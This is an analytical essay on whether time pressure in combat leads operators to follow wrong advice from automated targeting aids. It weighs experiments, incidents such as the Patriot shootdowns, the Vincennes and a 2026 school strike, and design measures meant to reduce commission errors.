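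Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they measure. People can give advice more weight without changing any decision, as the pathologists did. Overall performance can improve while commission errors become more common. Consulting an aid more often is also different from deferring to it. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) reports that people in a simulated missile-planning task called on the automation more under pressure without clearly changing how they solved the problem.

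An operator who sees a "hostile" label is most like the participants in the alien puzzles who saw the recommendation first. She gets the label without spending any time, sees it before the evidence, and needs time to reject it. A short deadline would probably make her follow wrong labels somewhat more often, beyond the mistakes that hurry would cause anyway. The size of the increase would depend on how good she thinks the aid is and how quickly she can read the second display.

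## The argument from combat tempo to wrong engagements

Many critics of military AI fear that the pace of combat will lead people to attack the wrong targets on a machine's advice. Their argument has five premises:

1. Combat leaves people little time for each decision and gives them many other tasks.
2. People in that position lean more on automated aids.
3. The more they lean on an aid, the less they check it.
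4. The less they check it, the more of its wrong advice they follow.
5. Military aids make mistakes that their operators could detect.

If all five premises hold, faster combat should bring more commission errors, and so more wrong engagements (an engagement is an attack on a particular target). But if each link is only moderately strong, the overall effect can be very weak. The fourth premise links failing to check advice with following it when it is wrong. Among the medical students who prescribed drugs, failing to open the right reference page correlated at about 0.4 with following a wrong alert. If the links in the second and third premises were equally strong, and tempo had no other influence, the correlation between tempo and following wrong advice would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people to detect it reliably.

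### Who sets the deadline

The first premise is plainly true of air defence, where operators must act before an incoming missile arrives. It is less obviously true of strikes on buildings, because buildings do not move.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines sensor data and intelligence to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They add that before 2026, an Army corps using Maven with 20 people had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the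 war with Iran.

The first day's targets averaged one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer to decide on each, because many teams can work at once and planners can prepare a target list weeks before a war. If 50 teams had shared the targets equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Public accounts give neither the number of reviewers nor the time they spent.

There is a similar dispute about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Keating repeats reports that its users often acted as a "rubber stamp". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, commanders had some control over the pace. The objection to the first premise is that, in such cases, time is short because of a decision about workload,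 which a commander could change, and not because of combat itself.

### Turning to the aid under pressure

The military experiment most relevant to the second premise is a 2009 strike-planning study by Boussemart and colleagues, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the software for a plan. They had five minutes for each of two exercises. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

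The new orders doubled the odds that people would make more calls to the automation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). But Boussemart and colleagues found no measurable change in scores, or in three sequences of actions that made up about 85 per cent of what people did on screen.

Time pressure may not explain the extra calls to the software, because the new orders made the first plan obsolete and gave people a second problem to solve, which was itself a reason to call it again. A cleaner test would give everyone the new orders and vary only the time left. The software's plans were rarely the best available, but they always obeyed the firm rules about which missile could fly which mission, so the experiment could not produce the kind of commission errors that matter here. Time pressure can evidently also keep people from using an aid. Several participants said afterwards that they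 should have used the automation after the orders changed, but had felt too pressed to think of it.

Serving personnel may also distrust the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part (Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

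This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to machines by default. It is weaker evidence about commission errors, because people who are generally reluctant to approve strikes may still fail to spot the wrong ones. The comparisons Shereshevsky describes also concern the source of the information, the collateral damage and the amount of detail, so they don't show what the same people would do under a deadline. In several civilian experiments, people gave advice more weight when they were hurried.

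### Where the saved time goes

The third premise leaves out the time an aid can free for checking. Suppose the air-defence operator needs 12 seconds to sort a routine track by hand and 2 seconds with the aid. Over ten tracks she saves 100 seconds, enough to read the second display six times. She relies on the aid more than before but also checks the doubtful labels better.

One participant in the strike-planning study did something like this. He trusted the algorithm and used it after the new orders arrived, then reassigned a pair of missiles by hand. He outscored everyone else under pressure.

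The operator's superiors decide whether she keeps her 100 seconds. They may give her more tracks, or remove the colleague who shared her existing ones. The comparison between 20 people with Maven and 2,000 without it suggests that armed forces take at least part of the gain by using fewer people. The comparison doesn't show how many checks they dropped, because much of the work of those 2,000 may have been collecting and passing on data.

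There is very little direct military evidence on this premise. To test it, researchers would have to give people advice that is sometimes wrong, under both short and long deadlines, and record which evidence they consult about it. The civilian results are mixed. Alerts reduced how much medical students read, but sleep-deprived students checked their aid more.

### Wrong advice in military tasks

The best-known military experiment on wrong advice is Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman's *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should attack it. Sometimes they had an information aid, which left the choice to them, and sometimes they had one of three decision aids, the most specific of which recommended a single choice. The aids were right 60 or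 80 per cent of the time.

People chose correctly 89 per cent of the time without an aid and 70 per cent of the time when an aid gave wrong advice. Wrong advice did the most harm when the more reliable aid gave it as a specific recommendation, which fits the pattern Parasuraman and Manzey later reported in their review.

A drop of 19 percentage points below a manual baseline is strong evidence that wrong advice misleads people in a targeting task. It doesn't connect the error to tempo, because the researchers varied the kind of aid and its reliability but not the time available. The aid might still have improved accuracy overall. If people were 70 per cent accurate when given wrong advice by an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would have matched their unaided accuracy by choosing correctly in about 94 per cent of the cases where the advice was right.

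Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age, surveyed in 2022. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

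On the easier aircraft, where all the evidence was visible, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to cover all easy rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. (The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds, close to the reported total of 516.) For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives switching rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

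They also report that about 45 per cent of each group rejected correct advice, and conclude that people were more prone to distrust the algorithm than to defer to it. This conclusion is doubtful because they counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it, and the totals imply that the 45 per cent includes people whose first answer was already correct.

The cadets' low rate is encouraging, but several features of the design favoured it. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, whereas an operator looking at a "hostile" label has not first recorded a judgement. The evidence was simple and on the same screen, and nobody had another task. The experiment also did not isolate time pressure, because everyone had a deadline and the shorter limits came with other changes in difficulty. People in the control condition could not revise their answers, so some switches may have been second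 thoughts unrelated to the advice. Cadets also did better in practice rounds (77 per cent correct, against 52), although they still made fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for this.

The civilians came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It found that people with the least experience of AI tended slightly towards distrust, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If that holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them more willing to follow wrong advice than they would have been without it.

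Chierici (2025) gives a much higher range in *The Perils of Automation Bias*, stating that people follow AI into errors 30 to 90 per cent of the time and citing 2024 work by Dudek and Schulte on time-sensitive decisions. A figure in that range can't support the argument from tempo without the error rate for the same decisions made unaided or made slowly.

The main objection to the fourth premise comes from the Berlin spacecraft experiments. Participants made 19 of the 46 commission errors after complete checking, so a crew may open every display and still fail to take in the information.

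### Mistakes under fire without an aid

Soldiers also attack the wrong people when no machine has misled them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

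An experiment with Australian officer cadets suggests the same thing. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets control a simulated remote weapon while watching clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip someone approached or walked past friendly troops, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

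The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In one set of clips, the cadets made the right decision much less often when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle. Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and suggest that this may have led some to ignore them. The cadets could also see the object and had no other task.

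Unaided errors matter to the argument because an aid can increase commission errors while reducing errors overall. It could therefore cause some of the wrong engagements that critics fear and still reduce the total.

This defence of the aid assumes that the crew makes the same number of decisions as before. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Even if the share of mistaken targets fell from 5 per cent to 1, mistaken attacks would rise from 5 a year to about 180, provided commanders attacked everything on the list. He is concerned with lawful targets, because armed forces have never had the capacity to attack everything the law allows. But the same arithmetic applies to mistakes, even without automation bias.

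### Errors that nobody on the spot could detect

In some of the most alarming experiments, participants could not check the advice, so following it was not a commission error. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports* by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, volunteers identified people in briefly displayed images as enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

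The volunteers trusted the robot too much, since its advice was worthless. But they could not check that advice, because the marked images had already gone from the screen. The result is therefore more relevant to how people treat advice when they are unsure of their memory than to whether they neglect evidence in front of them.

In real operations, the fault may lie in the data that both the aid and the operator use. If an old database lists a building as a barracks, an operator who checks the aid's recommendation against that database will find that they agree. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in the input can produce substantially different outputs from statistical AI, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. An operator can learn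 a simple aid's typical errors, such as mislabeling aircraft that fly fast and low, but it is much harder to learn when to doubt a system whose mistakes have no obvious pattern.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

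According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 findings on the Tornado, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target, and fired. The inquiry criticised the system's broad criteria for classifying such missiles and the crew's training, which had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture.

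In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one sortie in 4,500 had produced a false missile label, there would have been about as many false labels as true ones.

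Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot who studies automation bias, put more weight on the operators' situation. In a 2006 paper she wrote that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that operators with too little training had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Her ten seconds and the inquiry's minute may measure different things, since a crew can watch a track for longer than the system gives them to veto.

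The Tornado case meets most of the definition of a commission error. The classification was wrong, and the crew acted on it. It is doubtful, however, whether contradicting evidence was available to them. The missing reply seemed to confirm the classification, and the equipment that might have corrected it was absent. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited, but waiting would have been fatal if the classification had been right. The crew made the one check available to them, so reduced checking explains little of this error.

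The F/A-18 case may not involve an aid in the sense used here. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, recounts that the system displayed a false ballistic missile track. The crew received an order to ready the launchers, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. If his account is right, nobody accepted a recommendation to shoot.

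### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civil code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A crew member had probably picked up that code from another aircraft on the ground.

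The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. It concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. The display gave the aircraft's height as a number, so the crew had to compare readings over time to see whether it was climbing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that in this case Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. That slightly overstates the system's role, since Aegis had the right height and code but the crew had to make the identification. But they are right that the crew did not defer to a machine. The false information came from people who misread or misreported correct data, so this was not a commission error.

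Time pressure and cognitive load are better documented in this case than in the others, and they apparently contributed to a wrong engagement in a way that the five premises don't cover. If the crew had relied more on the system's recorded data, the airliner might have survived.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, over 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

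US military investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings when Military Times covered the September hearing. Keating thinks outdated data was the likely cause, and adds that over-reliance on AI-synthesised intelligence may already have led to civilian casualties in Iran. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

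These explanations can overlap, but each describes a different kind of failure. If planners chose the site from an old target list and used Maven only to schedule the strike, that would be a database error. If the software recommended the site from stale records and the reviewers had access only to the same records, the advice was wrong, but nobody at that stage could easily have detected it. The strike would involve a commission error only if a reviewer accepted the system's recommendation when recent imagery or a warning was available.

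The school's website shows that the truth was public, but not that the person who approved the target could have found it in the time allowed or had any reason to look. No published account establishes how long the reviewers had, how many other targets they were handling or which sources they opened. The makers of the software involved may not know either. The Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time, and in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

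According to Keating's summary, Bloomberg reported in September that Palantir had since changed Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. The change would make sense after an error in the data even if Maven had not proposed the target, so it is not an admission that Maven did.

### The Chinese ship

An incident from the same war came much closer to the pattern critics describe, although it ended without an attack. In the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that a report circulated across the US military in the spring had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

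Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account more fully. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake. The account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

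This may be a textbook example of automation bias, as Keating calls it, but the important facts are missing. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is unclear what checks anyone made before the report circulated, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. Officials found the error once they looked, so contradicting evidence was probably available to someone. It is unknown whether the analyst had that evidence, was short of time or was overloaded.

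The officers who received the report, by contrast, were relying on what looked like a colleague's work, so they had no particular reason to ask what the chatbot had been given or how it had reached its conclusion. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because it made an unchecked answer look checked. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that, according to officials, the US government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

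The late discovery also counts somewhat against the argument from tempo, because officials checked the report shortly before the boarding, when time was shortest and the stakes were highest. This fits the calculation of what a check is worth, since a clash with China would be far worse than a few hours' delay. However, one lucky discovery doesn't show that such checks are a dependable safeguard.

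### Whether approval amounts to control

In September 2026 witnesses debated these risks before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she doubted that a person supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, and said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that deciding this quickly makes it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

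Military institutions reply that a person still decides whether to use force. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, Israel's position is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, whatever AI tools are involved. The article acknowledges the objection that rapid target suggestions may leave too little time for precautions, and responds that standing procedures require several steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit collateral damage.

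They also believe that speed protects people. If an enemy launcher will fire in five minutes, a decision that takes ten comes too late to stop it. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims (a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified, accepted part of this argument, noting that AI can help to verify intelligence, detect changes in imagery and decide which incoming drones and missiles to deal with first.

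Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot both keep their present form of oversight and target at machine speed, so they should redesign the oversight. That seems right for fixed targets, where a commander can often take another hour, but it is less helpful to a Patriot crew with one minute to decide.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by control. Military officials are describing who has the authority to approve a strike, while the witnesses are asking whether that person would stop a wrong one. Approval rates alone can't answer the witnesses' question. An officer who approves 99 of every 100 recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny, or she may have an excellent aid. But if 5 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, she has stopped at most one of them.

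To make that calculation, the Pentagon would have to find out how many recommendations were wrong. At the hearing, Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon is verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Klasing proposed that its annual reports on civilian casualties include the role of AI, which the law does not specifically require. The Pentagon's capacity to investigate may also be shrinking. In May its inspector general found that the program for reducing civilian harm had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for the program's data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

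## Measures that reduce commission errors when time is short

An operator looking at a false "hostile" label needs help before she acts on it. Researchers have tried making people answerable for their decisions, adding a second person, warning people about the automated aid, changing what it displays and having people decide before they see its advice. A useful measure should reduce how often people follow wrong advice without preventing too many correct decisions or taking too much time. It should also work when people are hurried or busy, but few of the experiments tested this.

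### Making people answerable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had 181 people use an automated monitoring aid and varied what they were accountable for. Participants accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more and made fewer errors, while those accountable for speed checked it least.

Accountability can make commission errors more likely if operators are judged on speed. An air-defence operator may know that firing on an airliner would lead to an inquiry, but she is still under pressure to be fast if her commander asks every evening how many tracks she cleared.

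Another explanation is that the goals themselves changed how people behaved, rather than the prospect of answering for them. People told that accuracy matters may try harder to be accurate even if nobody will question them afterwards. Participants held accountable for speed checked least, which fits this explanation well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group given the same goal but not expecting to answer for it. If the goal alone were enough, a commander could get most of the benefit by stating clearly that a correct identification matters more than a quick one.

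Other results on accountability are mixed. Accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots in the 1998 false-fire experiment, perhaps because they already felt responsible for their aircraft. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with an AI-based dashboard. Those reminded of their responsibility did not check the recommendations more, but those told about possible system errors did. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

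The experiment closest to combat is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students did a simulated combat search with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites it as evidence that accountability improves performance. But the students could have performed better overall without following less of the aid's wrong advice.

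Raising the stakes has reduced commission errors more directly. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of a fallible aid, and could pay a small sum to check its advice with a calculator. When more money depended on the decision, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also found the work more demanding and generally took longer. Shaw and Nave's participants likewise rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. Motivation can only help, however, if operators have time for the extra checks.

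### A second person and a warning

In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, having a partner made no significant difference, though the partner had little chance to help. Skitka told both members of each pair to monitor the instruments, but the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons.

Even so, pairs did no better than people working alone. Participants followed 54 per cent of the wrong directives on average. If two partners had each been misled that often, independently of each other, and either could have stopped the response, pairs would have followed only about 29 per cent. The lack of improvement suggests that partners overlook the same things or leave the checking to each other.

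The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction.

| What participants learned beforehand | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, report that a briefing explaining the errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The share of wrong directives that people followed fell from 64 to 43 per cent. A display prompt that read "Verify" made no difference. It appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't help people tell which ones to doubt.

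It is less clear that the explanation added much to the order to check. If the 48 pairs and 48 solo participants were divided equally among the three groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 2.1 errors for the reduction from 3.84 to 2.59, and about −0.2 to 1.7 for the difference between the second and third rows. Skitka reports the latter difference as significant, although this interval includes zero.

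Briefings did not help in a parallel experiment with 48 professional pilots, published in 2001. The crews followed wrong advice despite training and prompts to verify, and some again remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. All the pilots flew in pairs, so the experiment could not show whether a second pilot helped. With only 24 crews, it could also have missed a moderate benefit from the briefing. But pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so a reminder may add little.

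A warning has the advantage of taking no time during the shift, but an operator who has been warned still has to check the aid. None of these experiments varied the workload or the time limit. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with an aid's actual mistakes works better than a warning alone.

### Advice about ice

Researchers at the University of Illinois tested different displays on pilots who had to respond urgently to icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Pilots need to know where the ice is because wing stalls and tail stalls call for largely opposite responses.

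Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe an experiment in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. The information was right 70 per cent of the time. Pilots could also feel the aircraft or its controls shake, as they would in real icing. This gave them some evidence against wrong advice, though the shaking was easy to misread in a hurry.

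Pilots stalled on 30 per cent of approaches without the aid, 18 per cent when the aid gave correct information and 89 per cent when it gave wrong information. If those rates apply to similar approaches, an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time would lead to stalls on about 39 per cent of them, so pilots would be safer without it. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time just to match the stall rate without it. Pilots usually avoided a stall on their own, so correct information could help on far fewer approaches than wrong information could harm.

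Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, report that wrong information did the most harm on command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. They preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that a command display may still be better when a pilot must respond immediately, while a status display suits decisions that allow more time or have very serious consequences if wrong. This advice does not settle which display to give an air-defence crew, whose decisions can be both urgent and very serious.

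The experiment also did not vary time pressure. All the pilots dealt with icing as it developed, so the results show how the displays performed in an urgent task, but not whether status displays reduce the effects of a shorter deadline.

In a later icing experiment, McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found that pilots did better when they could see how confident the aid currently was. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

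Pilots who saw the updates were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. When time is short, a pilot can act on the advice, watch what the aircraft does and correct any mistake, instead of checking everything first. An air-defence crew could do the same with reversible steps, such as readying a launcher or sending a warning, but not with a missile already in flight.

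### Spending checks where they are needed

A confidence display could also save time by showing which advice most needs a check. Suppose an aid labels 200 tracks "hostile", 100 with 95 per cent confidence and 100 with 65 per cent, and both figures are accurate. Forty labels are wrong, 35 of them in the low-confidence group. If each check against the second display takes fifteen seconds, checking every label would take 50 minutes. Checking only the low-confidence labels would take 25 minutes and still cover 35 of the 40 mistakes.

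An operator who is short of time can use the aid's confidence to choose which labels to check only if the aid is less confident when it is wrong. If it were equally confident about every label, its confidence would not help her choose, and if it were most confident about its mistakes, she would check the correct labels and miss the wrong ones. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, make the related point that people have to adjust their trust in current AI systems when a system's performance changes or other sources contradict it.

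Confidence displays have not helped in every task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024), participants received advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, and showing the aid's confidence in each piece of advice did not make them more accurate. This task differs from the icing task in at least one important way. A pilot can see whether the aircraft is responding and try something else, whereas a participant's decision is over once they accept a vehicle.

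### Aids that show their reasoning

In the same experiment, Tatasciore et al. had more success with transparency, meaning that the aid showed the reasons for its advice. Participants who saw more of the aid's reasoning used its advice more accurately and reached correct decisions faster. For the air-defence operator, a transparent aid might display the height, course and missing identification signal that led to its "hostile" label. She could then compare those facts with the second display without working out what the aid had considered.

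In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a similar task to examine transparency under two time limits. People had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and they noticed fewer of the aid's mistakes with the shorter limit. This is direct evidence that time pressure leads people to accept more wrong advice. However, the study had no manual baseline, so it does not show that time pressure made people more susceptible to the aid.

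To offset time pressure, transparency has to improve performance more when time is short than when it is not. Suppose people catch 70 per cent of an aid's mistakes in 25 seconds and 50 per cent in 12. If transparency raises the figures to 80 and 60 per cent, it is well worth having, but the gap between them is still 20 percentage points. If it raises them to 75 and 65 per cent, the gap falls by half, to 10 points.

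Transparency also helps less consistently than the first result suggests. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some experiments found no benefit, and that in others people became more inclined to agree with the aid and used it less accurately.

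The calculator experiment suggests one reason, since more transparency led participants to check the advice less and their decisions were no more accurate. Checking less may be an efficient use of time if the display already contains what a check would reveal. It is dangerous if the display only makes wrong advice look well founded, because the operator then relies on the aid's own account instead of checking independently.

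People may not know when they need the extra information that a more transparent display provides. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants chose the more transparent display on 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but having the choice did not improve their use of the aid. When the more transparent display was always on, participants were faster but no more accurate. A pooled analysis of this work and the group's earlier experiments found that transparency improved both accuracy and speed.

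Removing the recommendation and leaving only the information might prevent some commission errors, but it may also make decisions slower and less accurate overall. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore et al., 2025), participants were faster and more accurate overall when they had recommendations. Extra information improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation, although they seemed to study it more carefully without one. These results cover all decisions, so the recommendations may still have caused some commission errors.

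Transparency may also help some people more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that people's ability to use the information may depend on how well they control their attention. Extra tasks make attention harder to control, so the information could be least useful to the busiest operators. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of tasks.

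The aids in the vehicle experiments showed structured information about a few options, but a language model can produce several paragraphs of reasons for a wrong answer, which take longer to read. A better display for a hurried user would link each claim to the original report or image. It would still need testing in an experiment that includes wrong answers, a deadline and a group without the AI.

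### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to stop advice from replacing a person's own judgement is to withhold the advice until the person has made a judgement. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two co-workers tested several designs meant to discourage people from quickly accepting an AI's advice. One made people decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing an explanation, but people liked them less.

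The first design has an advantage over a "Verify" prompt because the operator can't comply without making some judgement, though it may be a careless one. If she records "hostile" after a glance and the label then matches, she will probably be more confident than before, although neither judgement involved a proper check.

When time is short, people who answer before seeing advice tend to keep their own answer. Having them answer first may therefore protect them from wrong advice partly by making them ignore correct advice too.

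If the air-defence operator has to judge every routine track by hand first, she also loses all the time the aid would have saved. Assessing only the tracks that the aid labels "hostile" would take far less time. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks in a month, the aid labelled 68 "hostile", 49 of them wrongly. At fifteen seconds per track, independent assessment would take more than four hours for all 1,000 tracks but only 17 minutes for those 68, and it would still cover every false "hostile" label. The aid would have to show "needs assessment" on these tracks at first and reveal its label after the operator had made her judgement. She could still guess the label, so her judgement would not be fully independent, but she would at least have opened the second display.

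This rule would not help with the one hostile track that the aid failed to label. It would also be a poor choice when the 68 labels arrive together.

### Making room for the check

If six "hostile" labels appear in one minute and each takes 15 seconds to check on the second display, the operator would need 90 seconds to check them all. She cannot do so in time, no matter how well she has been trained or who will question her afterwards. Telling her to be careful would only make her choose which labels to leave unchecked. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* examines feedback that tells people whose trust is misplaced to take their time and check the display carefully, but this advice is sensible only when they have enough time to follow it.

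A designer can make each check faster. Placing the civil code, the route and the change in height beside the label might cut a check from fifteen seconds to eight, so that six checks take 48 seconds. The display should show whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, which the Vincennes crew had to work out from successive numbers. It would need testing with wrong labels, because people can look at a reading without taking it in.

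A commander can also reserve time for checking. She might forbid an attack on a building until someone has compared the recommendation with recent imagery, or let an aircraft come closer before the crew must decide. Delaying the attack does little harm if the building will still be there in an hour. Letting a hostile aircraft come closer puts the base in more danger, so the commander has to weigh that risk against the chance of shooting down an airliner.

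Finally, each person can have fewer decisions to make. Two operators who divide the six labels between them need 45 seconds each. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, the second person watched the same instruments and also had arithmetic to do. Dividing the tracks gives each operator time for a check that neither could otherwise complete, but only if the commander does not then give both of them more tracks.
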